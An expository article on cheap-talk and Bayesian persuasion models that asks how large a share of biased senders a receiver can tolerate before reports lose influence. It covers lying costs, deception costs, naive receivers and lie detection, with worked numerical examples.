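# When truthful reporting survives biased senders in cheap-talk and persuasion models

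## The basic model of a report from a sender who may be biased

Economists use sender-receiver models to study how much a person can learn from someone who knows more but may have different goals. The sender knows something about the world and reports on it, and the receiver reads the report and acts. The receiver might be an investor reading an analyst's recommendation, a minister listening to a civil servant, or a shopper asking a salesman or chatbot which laptop to buy. Usually the receiver cannot check the report before acting or see what the sender stands to gain from it. Economists also use these models to study how much bias among senders it takes to stop the truth from getting through.

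In the simplest version, the receiver is uncertain about one fact, called the state, which is either 1 (favourable) or 0 (unfavourable). For example, a drug either works or does not. The receiver's prior is his probability of state 1 before he hears anything. He takes the favourable action, prescribing the drug, only if his probability of state 1 reaches his action threshold, q. Suppose his prior is 50% and his threshold is 75%, which is the right threshold if a wrong prescription does three times as much harm as a right one does good. Without more information, he does not prescribe the drug.

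Bayes' rule gives his probability after a report. Writing p for the prior:

P(state 1 | report) = p × P(report | state 1) ÷ [p × P(report | state 1) + (1 − p) × P(report | state 0)]

Suppose a sender always reports "favourable" in state 1 and does so a fifth of the time in state 0. A favourable report then raises the receiver's probability of state 1 from 50% to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%, and he acts. An unfavourable report lowers it to zero, because the sender only reports "unfavourable" in state 0.

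The report affects this calculation only through how often the sender sends it in each state, so its wording doesn't matter. The receiver therefore needs a belief about how the sender reports in each state, and a strategic sender chooses how to report based on how she expects the receiver to interpret her reports.

### Cheap talk, babbling and persuasion

Cheap talk is communication by messages that cost nothing to send, bind no one and cannot be verified. Game theorists usually analyse it with perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In such an equilibrium the sender, in every state, sends a message that serves her best given how the receiver will respond. The receiver takes the action that serves him best given his beliefs, which he forms by applying Bayes' rule to the sender's strategy. Bayes' rule does not determine his belief after a message that the sender never sends, and the theory leaves that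 belief open.

Every cheap-talk game has an uninformative equilibrium, called babbling. In the construction given in *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007), the receiver ignores every message and acts on his prior. The sender then has no reason to prefer one message to another, so she may as well choose without regard to the state. If she does, her messages carry no information, and the receiver is right to ignore them. This argument doesn't depend on a conflict of interest, so it holds even when the two want exactly the same thing. A cheap-talk model can therefore show that informative reporting is possible, but it needs a further assumption to rule out babbling.

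Finding the good equilibria is harder. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that even approximating the sender's best equilibrium is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently on large problems. The paper also gives a linear-time algorithm for computing that equilibrium when the receiver has only two actions, as in the drug example.

Sometimes there is no equilibrium in which the report changes what the receiver does. Suppose the sender wants the prescription written whatever the state, and the receiver knows this. The receiver's beliefs after the various messages must average out to his prior of 50%, so at least one message leaves him at 50% or below, and he does not write the prescription. If some other message made him write it, even occasionally, the sender would always send that one instead. So no message makes him write it.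 Sobel states the general principle that cheap talk can change actions only if senders with different information rank the receiver's actions differently.

The sender would do better if she could commit to a reporting rule before learning the state, as she does in Bayesian persuasion. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) contrasts this with cheap talk, where she chooses her message after seeing the state. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) works through an example by the economists Lipnowski and Ravid that uses the same prior and threshold. One of two projects is good, each with probability 1/2, and the receiver backs a project only if he is at least 75% sure it is the good one. The sender earns 2 if he backs project 2, 1 if he backs project 1, and nothing otherwise.

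With commitment, she recommends project 2 whenever it is good and also in a third of the cases where project 1 is good. Her recommendation of project 2 then leaves the receiver exactly 75% sure, he follows it, and she earns 5/3 on average. Without commitment the rule falls apart: a sender who sees that project 1 is good would recommend project 2 every time. Every message she uses in a cheap-talk equilibrium has to be worth the same to her, and the most she can get is 1. (The general recipe for the best rule under commitment goes by the name of concavification.)

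### A known bias: Crawford and Sobel's model

A sender's interests can fall between full agreement with the receiver's and direct opposition to them, as when she wants roughly what he wants but somewhat more of it. The standard model of this case comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its most common version, the state is a number t drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, which could represent the right budget for a project as a share of the maximum. The receiver chooses an action a and has a loss of (a − t)². The sender's loss is (a − t − b)², so her ideal action exceeds his by b, the bias. Both know b.

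Exact reporting cannot last when the sender is biased. If the receiver took reports at face value, a sender with b = 0.04 who saw 0.50 would say 0.54. The receiver would learn to subtract the bias, which would lead the sender to exaggerate more. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium the sender reports, in effect, only which of several intervals the state lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, later found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

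When the sender reports an interval, the receiver chooses its midpoint. A sender whose state t is on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between reporting either one, so her ideal action, t + b, must be halfway between their midpoints. This implies that each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest interval has length L, then N intervals have total length NL + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. L is positive only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1, so the largest N that satisfies this inequality is the largest number of intervals any equilibrium can have.

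For b = 0.04, the expression is 0.96 at N = 4 and 1.6 at N = 5, so four intervals fit. Their boundaries lie at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, and the receiver responds with actions of 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 and 0.755. For b = 0.12, only two intervals fit, with a boundary at 0.26 and actions of 0.13 and 0.63. The receiver's expected loss is about 0.013 in the four-interval equilibrium and 0.035 in the two-interval one, compared with 0.083 if he learns nothing. Kartik (2003) notes in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* that only the babbling equilibrium remains once b reaches 1/4.

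In both cases the intervals are narrow at the bottom and wide at the top, because a low report from a sender who wants a high number is easy to believe.

The sender's bias hurts her as well as the receiver. Her expected loss equals the receiver's plus b², so before she learns the state she also prefers the most informative equilibrium. It is less clear that they will play it, since there is also an equilibrium with each smaller number of intervals, down to babbling. Kartik argues for the most informative equilibrium on the grounds that misreporting nearly always has some cost in practice. He shows that in this uniform-quadratic case, even a vanishingly small cost eliminates all the other equilibria.

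The loss of exact reporting depends on a continuous state, which lets the sender shade the truth slightly. If the possible states are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, the smallest lie is a jump of 1/4, and a sender whose bias is below 1/8 would rather tell the truth. In a model with two states, the bias therefore has to be strong to prevent truthful reporting, and the usual assumption is that the sender wants the high action in both states.

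Garbled messages can also help the receiver. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, let a random error replace the sender's message with some small probability, and find that the right amount of error makes both parties better off at almost every level of bias. They trace the idea to an example by the game theorist Roger Myerson, in which a carrier pigeon arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in one state and not in the other, so a receiver who sees no pigeon cannot tell whether it got lost or was never sent. That doubt makes communication possible where a reliable channel would allow none. But the errors in *Noisy talk* are independent of the state and of the sender's wishes, whereas the errors a biased sender introduces all serve her purpose.

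### An unknown type

In most situations that motivate these models, the receiver does not know b. He faces a population of senders and cannot tell which kind he has drawn. The biased share, β, is the probability he assigns to the sender being biased before he receives any report.

An honest sender reports what she knows whatever the consequences. Sobel calls her a behavioural type, a player who follows a fixed strategy instead of optimising. An unbiased sender wants what the receiver wants but chooses her report strategically, so she may lie. For example, if she sees a state of 0.7 and expects the receiver to discount a report of "0.7" to 0.6, it may be best for him if she reports "0.8". A biased sender wants a different action from the one the receiver would choose if he knew the state.

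Honest senders, who always state the truth, change the game in a way that unbiased senders do not. Blume and colleagues point out that messages in a pure cheap-talk model get their meaning only from the sender's equilibrium behaviour, which makes honesty hard even to define. Honest senders tie messages to facts independently of that behaviour. They also limit babbling. With two possible reports, strategic senders can cancel the information in honest reports only by lying, and even if they always lie, they must make up at least half of the population to cancel all of it.

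The damage bias does depends on its form. In the table, a fifth of senders are biased, the rest are honest, and the prior is 1/2. The biased senders expect the receiver to lean towards whatever the report states. The beliefs come from Bayes' rule.

| Kind of bias | What biased senders report | Belief in state 1 after "favourable" | Belief in state 1 after "unfavourable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always upward | "favourable" in both states | 83% | 0% |
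| Upward or downward with equal chance | half always "favourable", half always "unfavourable" | 90% | 10% |
| Opposed to the receiver | the reverse of the state | 80% | 20% |

A possible upward bias makes good news less credible but doesn't affect the credibility of bad news. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, find a similar asymmetry in a richer model, where investors do not know whether an analyst's incentives match their own. Even slight uncertainty about this rules out full revelation. Under certain conditions, an analyst with aligned incentives can credibly convey unfavourable information, but never favourable information. In the model of *Credibility and cheap talk of securities analysts*, investors also react more to bad news than to good, and the gap is wider when they are more suspicious beforehand.

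An opposed sender cannot harm a receiver who knows she is opposed. He would reverse any informative report, so she would have to babble, and Wolitzky notes that every equilibrium of such a game gives both players the same payoff as babbling. She becomes dangerous when the receiver cannot tell her from honest senders, because he cannot reverse her reports without also reversing theirs.

Other models assume different kinds of uncertainty about the sender's bias. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), each sender privately knows whether her bias runs upward or downward, though the model concerns disclosure of evidence rather than cheap talk. *Truth and Deception* (2026) makes the size of the misalignment uncertain, because outsiders rarely observe an agent's pay structure or how willing she generally is to slant advice. In that model deception is costly, and if the sender's benefit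 from misleading is positive on average, greater uncertainty about that benefit, measured by its variance, reduces the average bias in reports.

### What it means for truthful reporting to survive

"Truthful reporting survives" can mean that unbiased senders still report what they know, that reports still change what the receiver does, or that biased senders also tell the truth, which is a much stronger claim.

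In the drug example, unbiased senders can keep telling the truth even when a favourable report no longer persuades the receiver to act. Suppose a fifth of senders are biased upward and the rest are unbiased. The unbiased senders have no reason to lie in a single report, while the biased ones lie whenever the state is 0. A favourable report then raises the receiver's belief that the state is 1 to 83%, so he acts. If half of senders are biased, the unbiased ones can still tell the truth, but a favourable report raises his belief only to 67%. This is below his threshold, so he does not act and their truthfulness helps no one. The critical share, β*, is the largest biased share at which a favourable report still leads him to act, and here it lies between a fifth and a half.

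Reports can also influence the receiver after unbiased senders stop reporting literally. An unbiased sender who says "0.8" because she expects the receiver to discount her report is not telling the truth, but a receiver who understands her habit still learns what he needs.

Biased senders will tell the truth only if they care about something other than the receiver's immediate action. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Wojciech Olszewski in which some senders are honest and the strategic ones want the receiver to think they are honest too. If they want this strongly enough, the only equilibrium has every sender revealing everything.

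## How large a biased share a single report can bear

In the drug example, a favourable report persuades the receiver when a fifth of senders are biased upward but not when half are. Bayes' rule gives the exact point where he stops acting. Suppose honest senders always report the state and biased senders always report "favourable". In state 1 everyone reports "favourable". In state 0 only the biased senders do, so the chance of a favourable report there is β. The receiver's belief is then

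P(state 1 | "favourable") = p ÷ [p + (1 − p)β]

He acts if this is at least q, which means that p(1 − q) must be at least (1 − p)qβ. The critical share is therefore

β* = p(1 − q) ÷ [(1 − p)q]

With a prior of 1/2 and a threshold of 3/4, β* is 1/3.

In terms of odds, β* is the receiver's prior odds divided by the odds he requires before acting. In the example, he starts at even odds and requires 3 to 1, so β* is 1/3. With the same prior, a receiver who has to be 90% sure requires 9 to 1 and can bear only one biased sender in nine. At 99%, he can bear one in 99. A less favourable prior has the same effect as a stricter threshold. Someone who starts at 25% and needs 75% can also bear one in nine. If the prior is already above the threshold, the formula gives a number greater than 1, which means the receiver acts without any report.

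The same fraction appeared in the persuasion example as the share of bad cases that a sender with commitment misreported. A population in which exactly a third of senders are biased produces the same pattern of reports without any commitment, because the honest senders report the remaining bad cases truthfully.

The receiver's behaviour changes abruptly at β*, but his welfare falls steadily as the biased share β rises to that point. If a right prescription counts as a gain of 1, the 75% threshold implies that a wrong one counts as a loss of 3. His average gain from following reports is then 0.5 per case if all senders are honest, and 0.5 − 1.5β if a share β are biased. The gain is 0.2 when a fifth of senders are biased and reaches zero when a third are, which is the point at which he stops listening.

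### Why randomising doesn't help

Above the critical share, biased senders lie so often that nobody acts on a favourable report. They would do better if they all lied less. Suppose half of senders are biased, and each of them reports "favourable" in only two thirds of the cases where the state is 0. Then a third of the reports in those cases are false, the receiver's belief after a favourable report is back at 75%, and he is willing to act.

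But this fails without commitment, as the persuasion rule did, because each biased sender prefers to send the favourable report every time. The receiver's belief then falls back to 67%.

A cleverer code doesn't help either. Whatever messages are available, biased senders will use only those most likely to make the receiver act, and they will use them in both states. The most credible such set includes every honest favourable report and no honest unfavourable one. Even then, the receiver's average belief after these messages is p ÷ [p + (1 − p)β], which is below q whenever β exceeds β*. At least one of the messages must leave him below his threshold, so he won't act on it, and it can't have been among the most persuasive. No equilibrium above β* has him acting on a report. (A cost of lying, or some chance that the receiver catches the lie, would change the argument, because a biased sender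 would then have a reason to hold back.)

Below β* the receiver can act on favourable reports, but for biased shares between 1/4 and 1/3 there is also an equilibrium in which he never acts. If he ignores every report, biased senders have nothing to gain or lose, so they are willing to report the reverse of the state. His belief after a favourable report is then 1 − β, which is below 75% if β is more than 1/4. This equilibrium is odd because it relies on biased senders lying against their own interest when the news is good. When β is below 1/4, there are enough honest senders that a favourable report persuades him whatever the biased senders do.

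### Other kinds of bias, and honest mistakes

The critical share depends on what the biased senders want. In the table, the prior is still 1/2 and the threshold is still 3/4, and the last column uses the same gains and losses as before.

| Kind of bias | Belief after "favourable" | Critical share | Value of following reports when β = 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always upward | 1 ÷ (1 + β) | 1/3 | 0.2 |
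| Upward or downward with equal chance | 1 − β/2 | 1/2 | 0.3 |
| Opposed to the receiver | 1 − β | 1/4 | 0.1 |

An opposed sender does the most damage because she reports "favourable" on bad drugs and "unfavourable" on good ones. An even mixture of upward and downward bias does the least damage, because a sender drawn from it is equally likely to give either report whatever the state, and so is right half the time.

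Downward-biased senders reduce the share of upward-biased senders that the receiver can bear. They withhold favourable reports when the state is 1, which makes the favourable reports that do arrive less credible. If a quarter of all senders are biased downward, the receiver can bear at most a quarter biased upward, compared with a third if all the others were honest. The total biased share he can bear rises from a third to a half, but only because it now includes senders whose lies don't produce false favourable reports.

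Honest senders also make mistakes. Let γ be the probability that an honest sender is right in either state, and go back to upward bias. With a prior of 1/2, the belief after a favourable report is [β + (1 − β)γ] ÷ (1 + β), and the critical share becomes

β* = (γ − q) ÷ (q + γ − 1)

| Accuracy of honest senders (γ) | Critical share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.23 |
| 80% | 0.09 |
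| 75% | 0 |

The receiver can tolerate only so many false favourable reports, and honest mistakes account for some of them. When honest senders are nearly perfect, each percentage point of lost accuracy lowers the critical share of biased senders by about 0.9 points. Near 75% accuracy, each point lowers it by about 2. A very small number of biased experts can therefore end the influence of honest but mediocre ones, and improving the experts' accuracy may help as much as removing the bias.

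### Senders who don't know

A sender who admits she has no information does no harm, because the receiver can ignore her report. An uninformed sender who guesses at random has the same effect as the even mixture of upward and downward bias, so the receiver can bear up to half of senders being of this kind. An uninformed sender who wants the drug prescribed will always report "favourable", so she belongs in β with the informed senders who want the same thing.

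With finer states and actions, uninformed senders also change how the informed ones report, sometimes for the better. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) studies this effect in Crawford and Sobel's model, where b is again the informed sender's upward bias. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's argument that a bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is, is a greater enemy of it than a liar. If every sender is informed, they report "low" when the state is below a cutoff of 0.5 − 2b and "high" when it is above. The closer the cutoff is to 0.5, the more the receiver learns.

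If uninformed senders want high actions, they always say "high". This makes "high" weaker evidence of a high state, so the cutoff moves further down, and both the receiver and the informed sender are worse off. If uninformed senders want low actions, they always say "low", and the receiver responds to "low" with a higher action than before. An informed sender with an upward bias then loses less by saying "low", so she says it in more states.

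By their formulas, when b = 0.2 and all senders are informed, the cutoff is 0.10 and the receiver's expected loss is 0.061. If a tenth of senders are uninformed and want high actions, the cutoff falls slightly to 0.095 and the loss rises to 0.064. If that tenth wants low actions, the cutoff rises to 0.23 and the loss falls to 0.054, even though one report in ten now carries no information. The benefit depends on b being large. With b = 0.12 and a fifth of senders uninformed and wanting low actions, the receiver does worse than with no uninformed senders.

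Srivastava and colleagues also consider uninformed senders who are equally likely to want high or low actions. Informative equilibria then exist for some biases between 1/4 and 1/2, where the standard model has only babbling equilibria. So Frankfurt's claim holds when the bullshitters and the liars are biased in the same direction, but can fail otherwise. These results don't apply to the drug example, because an upward-biased sender there reports "favourable" in both states, so there is no cutoff to move.

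### Actions that vary by degrees

The critical share exists because the receiver has only two actions. Suppose he chooses how much to invest instead of whether to prescribe, and his best choice equals his probability of state 1, as it does when his loss is the squared distance between his action and the state. With upward bias and a prior of 1/2, he chooses 1 ÷ (1 + β) after a favourable report, which is above 1/2 for every β below 1. Even if 90% of senders are biased, a favourable report raises his probability of state 1 from 50% to 53%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to zero.

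His expected loss is 0.25 without reports and β ÷ [2(1 + β)] with them. At a biased share of a third, where the two-action receiver gets no benefit, the reports still halve this receiver's loss. At 90% they reduce it by about 5%. Honest reports continue to affect his decision at any biased share below 100%, but they make little difference over a wide range of high shares.

A population of receivers with different thresholds behaves in the same way, even if each receiver makes a yes-or-no choice. Knapp (2021) gives a worked example in *Fake Reviews and Naive Consumers*. A product has one of five equally likely quality levels, from useless (worth 0) to excellent (worth 1). Half of reviewers are truthful, and the other half are fake and want to boost sales. Consumers buy if they expect the product to beat their best alternative, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the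 chance of a purchase equals the expected quality. If every fake reviewer writes "excellent", an "excellent" review is fake with probability 5/6. Consumers who know this still raise their estimate of the quality from 1/2 to 7/12 after reading one, and some buy because of it.

The published version, *Fake reviews and naive consumers* (Knapp, 2026), lets quality take any value from 0 to 1 and assumes that fake reviewers don't know it. If they all gave the top score, alert consumers would recognise the fakes, because real reviewers almost never give exactly that score. So fake reviewers spread their reviews over every score above some cutoff, c. If all consumers are alert and quality is uniformly distributed, c is 1 ÷ (1 + √β), where β is the share of reviews that are fake. Consumers take any score below c at face value and treat any score above it as if it were c. With half of reviews fake,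 c is 0.59. With 90% fake, it is 0.51, barely above the average quality of 0.5. The equilibrium exists for every share of fakes between 0 and 1, so here too reviews lose influence gradually as that share rises, with no threshold at which their influence suddenly disappears.

This may better describe a large market, where some buyer is always close to indifferent. A single official with one decision to make is closer to the drug example.

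### Receivers who take reports at face value

Some receivers don't consider that senders may be biased. In the drug example, a naive receiver prescribes after every favourable report, whatever the biased share β. His average gain is still 0.5 − 1.5β, but he keeps prescribing even when it is negative. If half of senders are biased, he loses 0.25 per case on average and would be better off with no reports.

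Adding a few naive receivers doesn't change the critical share for alert ones, but it gives biased senders a reason to report "favourable" in both states, because the naive receivers will act on that report. This removes the odd equilibrium between 1/4 and 1/3, which existed only if biased senders didn't care what they reported.

When the state is continuous, naive receivers can make communication more precise. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, add them to Crawford and Sobel's model, and everyone else knows the sender's bias b. If a share α of receivers is naive and the state has no upper limit, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reports the state plus b/α. For example, if b = 0.04 and α = 0.2, she exaggerates by 0.2, so she reports 0.50 when the state is 0.30. Alert receivers subtract 0.2 and learn the state exactly. Naive receivers believe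 the report and choose 0.50, above the 0.34 she would like.

That overshoot limits her exaggeration. If she exaggerated slightly more, the 80% of receivers who are alert would move closer to her ideal action, which is 0.04 away, while the 20% who are naive would move further above it, when they are already 0.16 too high. With quadratic losses, the two effects cancel because 0.8 × 0.04 equals 0.2 × 0.16. If the state has an upper limit, she cannot exaggerate high states as much. Ottaviani and Squintani construct an equilibrium for this case in which she reveals low states exactly and reports only intervals for high ones.

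Warning naive receivers can therefore reduce the information in reports. With fewer naive receivers, the sender has to exaggerate more to reach the same balance, so she reaches the limit of the available messages sooner and reveals a smaller range of states exactly. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that reducing the sender's bias is safer than educating her audience.

Knapp finds instead that when more consumers become alert to fake reviews, fake reviewers write more moderate reviews to stay credible. The remaining naive consumers gain because the fakes mislead them less, while consumers who were already alert lose because fakes now appear at scores that used to be trustworthy. In Knapp's five-level example, cutting the naive share from a half to a quarter leads fake reviewers, who used to write "excellent" every time, to write "good" about 9% of the time. Measured against the value of perfect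 information about the product, consumers who were already alert lose 1.6%, those who stay naive gain about 4%, and consumers as a whole gain about 21%, largely because more of them are now alert and alert consumers choose better than naive ones.

The disagreement comes from what alert receivers know. In Ottaviani and Squintani's model, they know the sender's bias exactly and can subtract it. Knapp's consumers don't know whether a given review is real, so they can't subtract a known bias. Knapp's assumption fits better when honest and biased senders are mixed together, and the case for warning people looks fairly strong there. However, the proof that consumers gain overall covers only cases where almost everyone or almost no one is naive. For naive shares in between, Knapp relies on numerical examples.

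Stronger claims can also persuade alert receivers less than weaker ones. Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, finds this in a model where the sender may be honest and the receiver may be naive. It also happens in Knapp's model. If half of reviews are fake and half of consumers are naive, solving his equation shows that fake scores start at about 0.76. An alert consumer believes a score of 0.76, but a perfect score leaves her estimate at only 0.51. Fake reviewers are willing to write perfect scores because naive consumers believe them.

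This affects unbiased senders too. If a real reviewer who wants to help consumers gives a perfect score to a product that deserves it, alert consumers will mostly dismiss the score. Knapp shows that a strategic reviewer therefore reports truthfully below the cutoff and gives the cutoff score to everything above it. She misleads naive consumers a little so that alert consumers will believe her, even when alert consumers are rare. Without naive consumers, she would have no reason to depart from the truth. So in this setting, any biased share, however small, prevents literally truthful reporting, but reports remain useful.

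A real reviewer's understatement also protects naive consumers. If all real reviewers behave this way, none of them scores above the cutoff, so fake reviewers stop doing so too. Knapp proves that, when quality is uniformly distributed, the outcome is then the same as if every consumer were alert, as long as the naive share is below (1 − √β) ÷ (1 + √β). This limit is 38% of consumers when a fifth of reviews are fake, and 17% when half are.

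### A receiver with some information of his own

The receiver usually knows something before he reads the report. In the drug example, suppose he has a hunch that is right 55% of the time and is independent of the report given the state. A favourable hunch raises his prior to 55% and the critical share to 0.41. An unfavourable one lowers them to 45% and 0.27. For biased shares between these two values, he acts on a favourable report only if his hunch is also favourable. If the hunch is right just 51% of the time, the two values are 0.35 and 0.32, so a little private information only turns the single threshold into a narrow range.

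That is not obvious, because other cheap-talk equilibria collapse under the same test. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* studies a single sender whose preferences are known to everyone and don't depend on the state. In one example, the receiver initially considers states 0 and 1 equally likely. He will adopt policy 1 if he is at least 60% sure of state 1, policy 0 if he is at least 60% sure of state 0, and neither policy otherwise. The sender gets 4 from policy 1, 3 from policy 0 and 1 from neither. In her best equilibrium, she recommends policy 1 whenever the state is 1 and in two thirds of the cases where it is 0. The receiver follows that recommendation two thirds of the time, so she earns 3 on average whichever policy she recommends. If the receiver has slight information of his own, this equilibrium survives with small adjustments.

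The result changes if the receiver has one more option, which he prefers when he is at least 80% sure of state 0 and which gives the sender nothing. To keep earning 3, she must prevent him from becoming that sure, so she has to send each of her two messages sometimes in each state. She will do this only if both messages are worth the same to her in each state. Once the receiver has any private information, his response to a message depends partly on the state, and no strategy of his can keep her indifferent in both states while she earns 3. Her best payoff therefore drops however weak his information is, in the worst case to 1, which she could have had by saying nothing. The paper proves that her best equilibrium survives slight private information only if she can achieve it without communication, or if one of her messages sometimes reveals a state for certain.

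Uncertainty about the sender's preferences can be just as destructive. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, adds small, private variations to the sender's preferences and finds that persuasion is then generically impossible if her preferences are statistically independent of the receiver's, but can survive if they depend slightly on the state.

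Both results concern equilibria that require a sender to be exactly indifferent between messages. In the drug example, a biased sender strictly prefers to send a favourable report when β is below the critical share β*, because the receiver then prescribes the drug after a favourable report but not after an unfavourable one. A small change in her preferences or a weak hunch held by the receiver therefore doesn't change her choice. Honest senders don't choose their reports strategically. If β is almost exactly β*, however, the receiver is close to indifferent, and even a very weak hunch can decide whether he prescribes.

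## Lying costs and the chance of being caught

So far, biased senders have faced no lying costs. In practice, a sender may be fined by an auditor, have to spend time falsifying figures, or simply dislike lying.

Suppose a biased sender in the drug example gains 1 when the receiver prescribes and loses k for any false report. If k is more than 1, she never lies. If k is less than 1 and the biased share is below a third, she lies about every bad drug and the receiver acts on her report, just as they would if k were zero.

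When lying was free, the receiver ignored all reports if more than a third of senders were biased. With a lying cost he can't do that, because biased senders would gain nothing from lying and would stop, and their favourable reports would then be true. Instead, they lie about just enough of the bad drugs to leave him 75% sure that a drug is good after a favourable report, and he acts on such a report with probability k. When half of senders are biased, they can lie about two-thirds of the bad drugs, a rate they couldn't sustain when lying was free.

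Even a tiny lying cost therefore gives reports some influence, whatever the share of biased senders. But the receiver gains nothing from that influence, because at exactly 75% he is indifferent between acting and not acting. He benefits only if the cost stops all biased senders from lying, or if it varies among them and deters enough of them to bring the share of willing liars below a third.

### Exaggeration that fools nobody

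When the state is continuous, the receiver can learn much more if lying is costly. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a lying cost to Crawford and Sobel's model, where b is the sender's upward bias. The cost rises at an increasing rate with the size of the lie. Kartik studies equilibria in which senders with higher states never make lower claims. In these equilibria, senders with low states exaggerate by predictable amounts, so the receiver can work out the state exactly, while senders with high states all make the highest possible claim.

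For example, let b be 0.12 and let a lie of size x cost the sender x², the same as an action that misses her ideal by x. Claiming slightly more would make the receiver infer a slightly higher state, so she exaggerates until the extra lying cost cancels the gain from doing so. Except near the bottom of the scale, this happens when she exaggerates by about 0.12. When the state is 0.50, she claims 0.62 and the receiver subtracts 0.12. When the state is above 0.83, she claims 1 and the receiver chooses 0.92. His expected loss is 0.0004, compared with 0.035 when lying is free. If lies cost a quarter as much, she claims 0.91 when the state is 0.50 and 1 whenever it is above 0.56, and his expected loss rises to 0.007.

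Because senders exaggerate, those in the highest states run out of higher claims to make, so some bunch together at the top claim however high the cost of lying. In earlier work with Ottaviani and Squintani, Kartik found that any positive cost allows full revelation if the state has no upper limit. With a limit, the bunched region grows as the cost falls, until it covers almost all states. Within that region, senders can at best reveal which interval the state is in, as in cheap talk, by wording the same top claim differently.

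The exaggeration doesn't fool the receiver, but a sender who stopped exaggerating would be worse off, because the receiver would still subtract the expected exaggeration from the report. This hurts honest senders too. In the first example, if nearly everyone else exaggerates and an honest sender sees and reports 0.50, the receiver infers 0.38.

### Disliking deception rather than falsehood

A sender may not mind telling a lie that nobody believes. In *Communication with endogenous deception costs* (Eilat and Neeman, 2023), her cost therefore depends on the gap between the belief her message creates and the belief her expected message would have created. Suppose all senders in the drug example are biased, and moving the receiver's belief from 0 to 1 costs them c. If c is at least 1, they can all tell the truth in equilibrium, since a lie gains them 1 and costs c. If c is lower, no report has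 any influence. Babbling is also an equilibrium at every c, because a sender cannot deceive a receiver who ignores her.

A stronger aversion to deception can hurt the receiver. When c reaches 4/3, a sender can keep to the rule from the persuasion example, under which she misreports a third of the bad drugs. A favourable report then creates a belief of 75%, so sending one when the rule calls for an unfavourable report costs her 4/3 × 3/4 = 1, which equals her gain. The sender prefers this rule to telling the truth, but it leaves the receiver with no benefit from her reports. In Eilat and Neeman's model, a high enough cost of deception amounts to full commitment.

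*Truth and Deception* gives the sender both kinds of cost and lets the literal truth mislead. The literally true message equals what she knows plus a random error, much as a candidate's grades may misstate her ability. She wants to raise the receiver's belief, but her payoff falls both when she departs from the literal truth and when she leaves him with a belief different from her own.

If the sender faces only a lying cost, she passes the whole error on to the receiver, and raising that cost reduces her exaggeration without making her reports more informative. A deception cost gives her a reason to remove the error, and she removes more of it when the lying cost is lower. The paper proves that, for any fixed positive deception cost, her reports approach full revelation as the lying cost falls towards zero.

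The table applies the paper's formulas to a sender who knows the state exactly. The state and the error each have a variance of 1, and the weight on the deception cost is 1.

| Weight on the lying cost | Average exaggeration | Variance left after the report | Sender's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.01 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.0001 | 49 |

In the last row the receiver learns almost everything from a sender who exaggerates by 99 standard deviations. But when the lying cost is exactly zero, the only equilibrium with linear reports and beliefs, the kind the paper studies, is babbling, although interval reports like Crawford and Sobel's remain possible. The result also requires messages without an upper limit and a sender who has to report. *Truth and Deception* acknowledges that a sender facing such losses would probably refuse to communicate if she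 could.

The paper advises those designing penalties to punish deception heavily and tolerate some literal falsehood. In the example, very high deception costs and a lying-cost weight of 1 bring reports close to full revelation, at an expected cost to the sender of about 1. Softening the penalty for false statements that mislead no one can bring that cost close to zero.

### When a lie may come to light

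Suppose now that lying is free again, but a checker exposes each false report with probability d and never flags a true one. A biased sender's favourable report about a bad drug goes unchallenged with probability 1 − d, so the critical share in the drug example becomes

β* = (1/3) ÷ (1 − d)

A checker who catches half of all lies doubles the critical share to 2/3. If the checker catches at least two thirds, there is no critical share, and the receiver acts on an unchallenged favourable report even if he knows every sender is biased. When every sender is biased, he learns only from the checker, because the senders say "favourable" whatever they know. False alarms reduce the benefit. If a checker who catches half of all lies also flags a tenth of true favourable reports, the critical share falls to 0.6, and the receiver turns down a tenth of the good drugs.

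Detection can also give a biased sender a reason to call a good drug "unfavourable". If the receiver ignores unchallenged reports, the sender can hope that the checker exposes the lie, which would prove that the drug works. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, find this behaviour in a model where the sender announces a reporting rule that only sometimes binds her.

When the rule always binds, Min and Ederer find that weak detection doesn't help the receiver, because the sender compensates by lying more. In the drug example, she misreports a third of the bad drugs if there is no checker and two thirds if the checker catches half of all lies. The receiver gains nothing until the detection probability d exceeds 2/3. Above that, the sender also misreports good drugs, and at d = 0.8 she calls 42% of them "unfavourable".

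When biased senders cannot commit and their share is below the critical level, they already lie about every bad drug. Because they cannot lie more, even weak detection helps the receiver. If a fifth of senders are biased, a checker who catches half of their lies raises the receiver's average gain from 0.2 to 0.35.

When the state is continuous, even a modest chance of detecting lies can produce full revelation. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) adds lie detection to Crawford and Sobel's model and lets the sender make precise claims such as "the state is 0.3". If the sender's bias b is at most 1/4, there can be an equilibrium in which the sender always tells the truth, even if the receiver detects fewer than half of lies. The receiver believes any claim he hasn't detected as a lie, and responds to a detected lie with an extreme action. By lying, the sender might get an action she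 likes, but she risks one that she may dislike very much.

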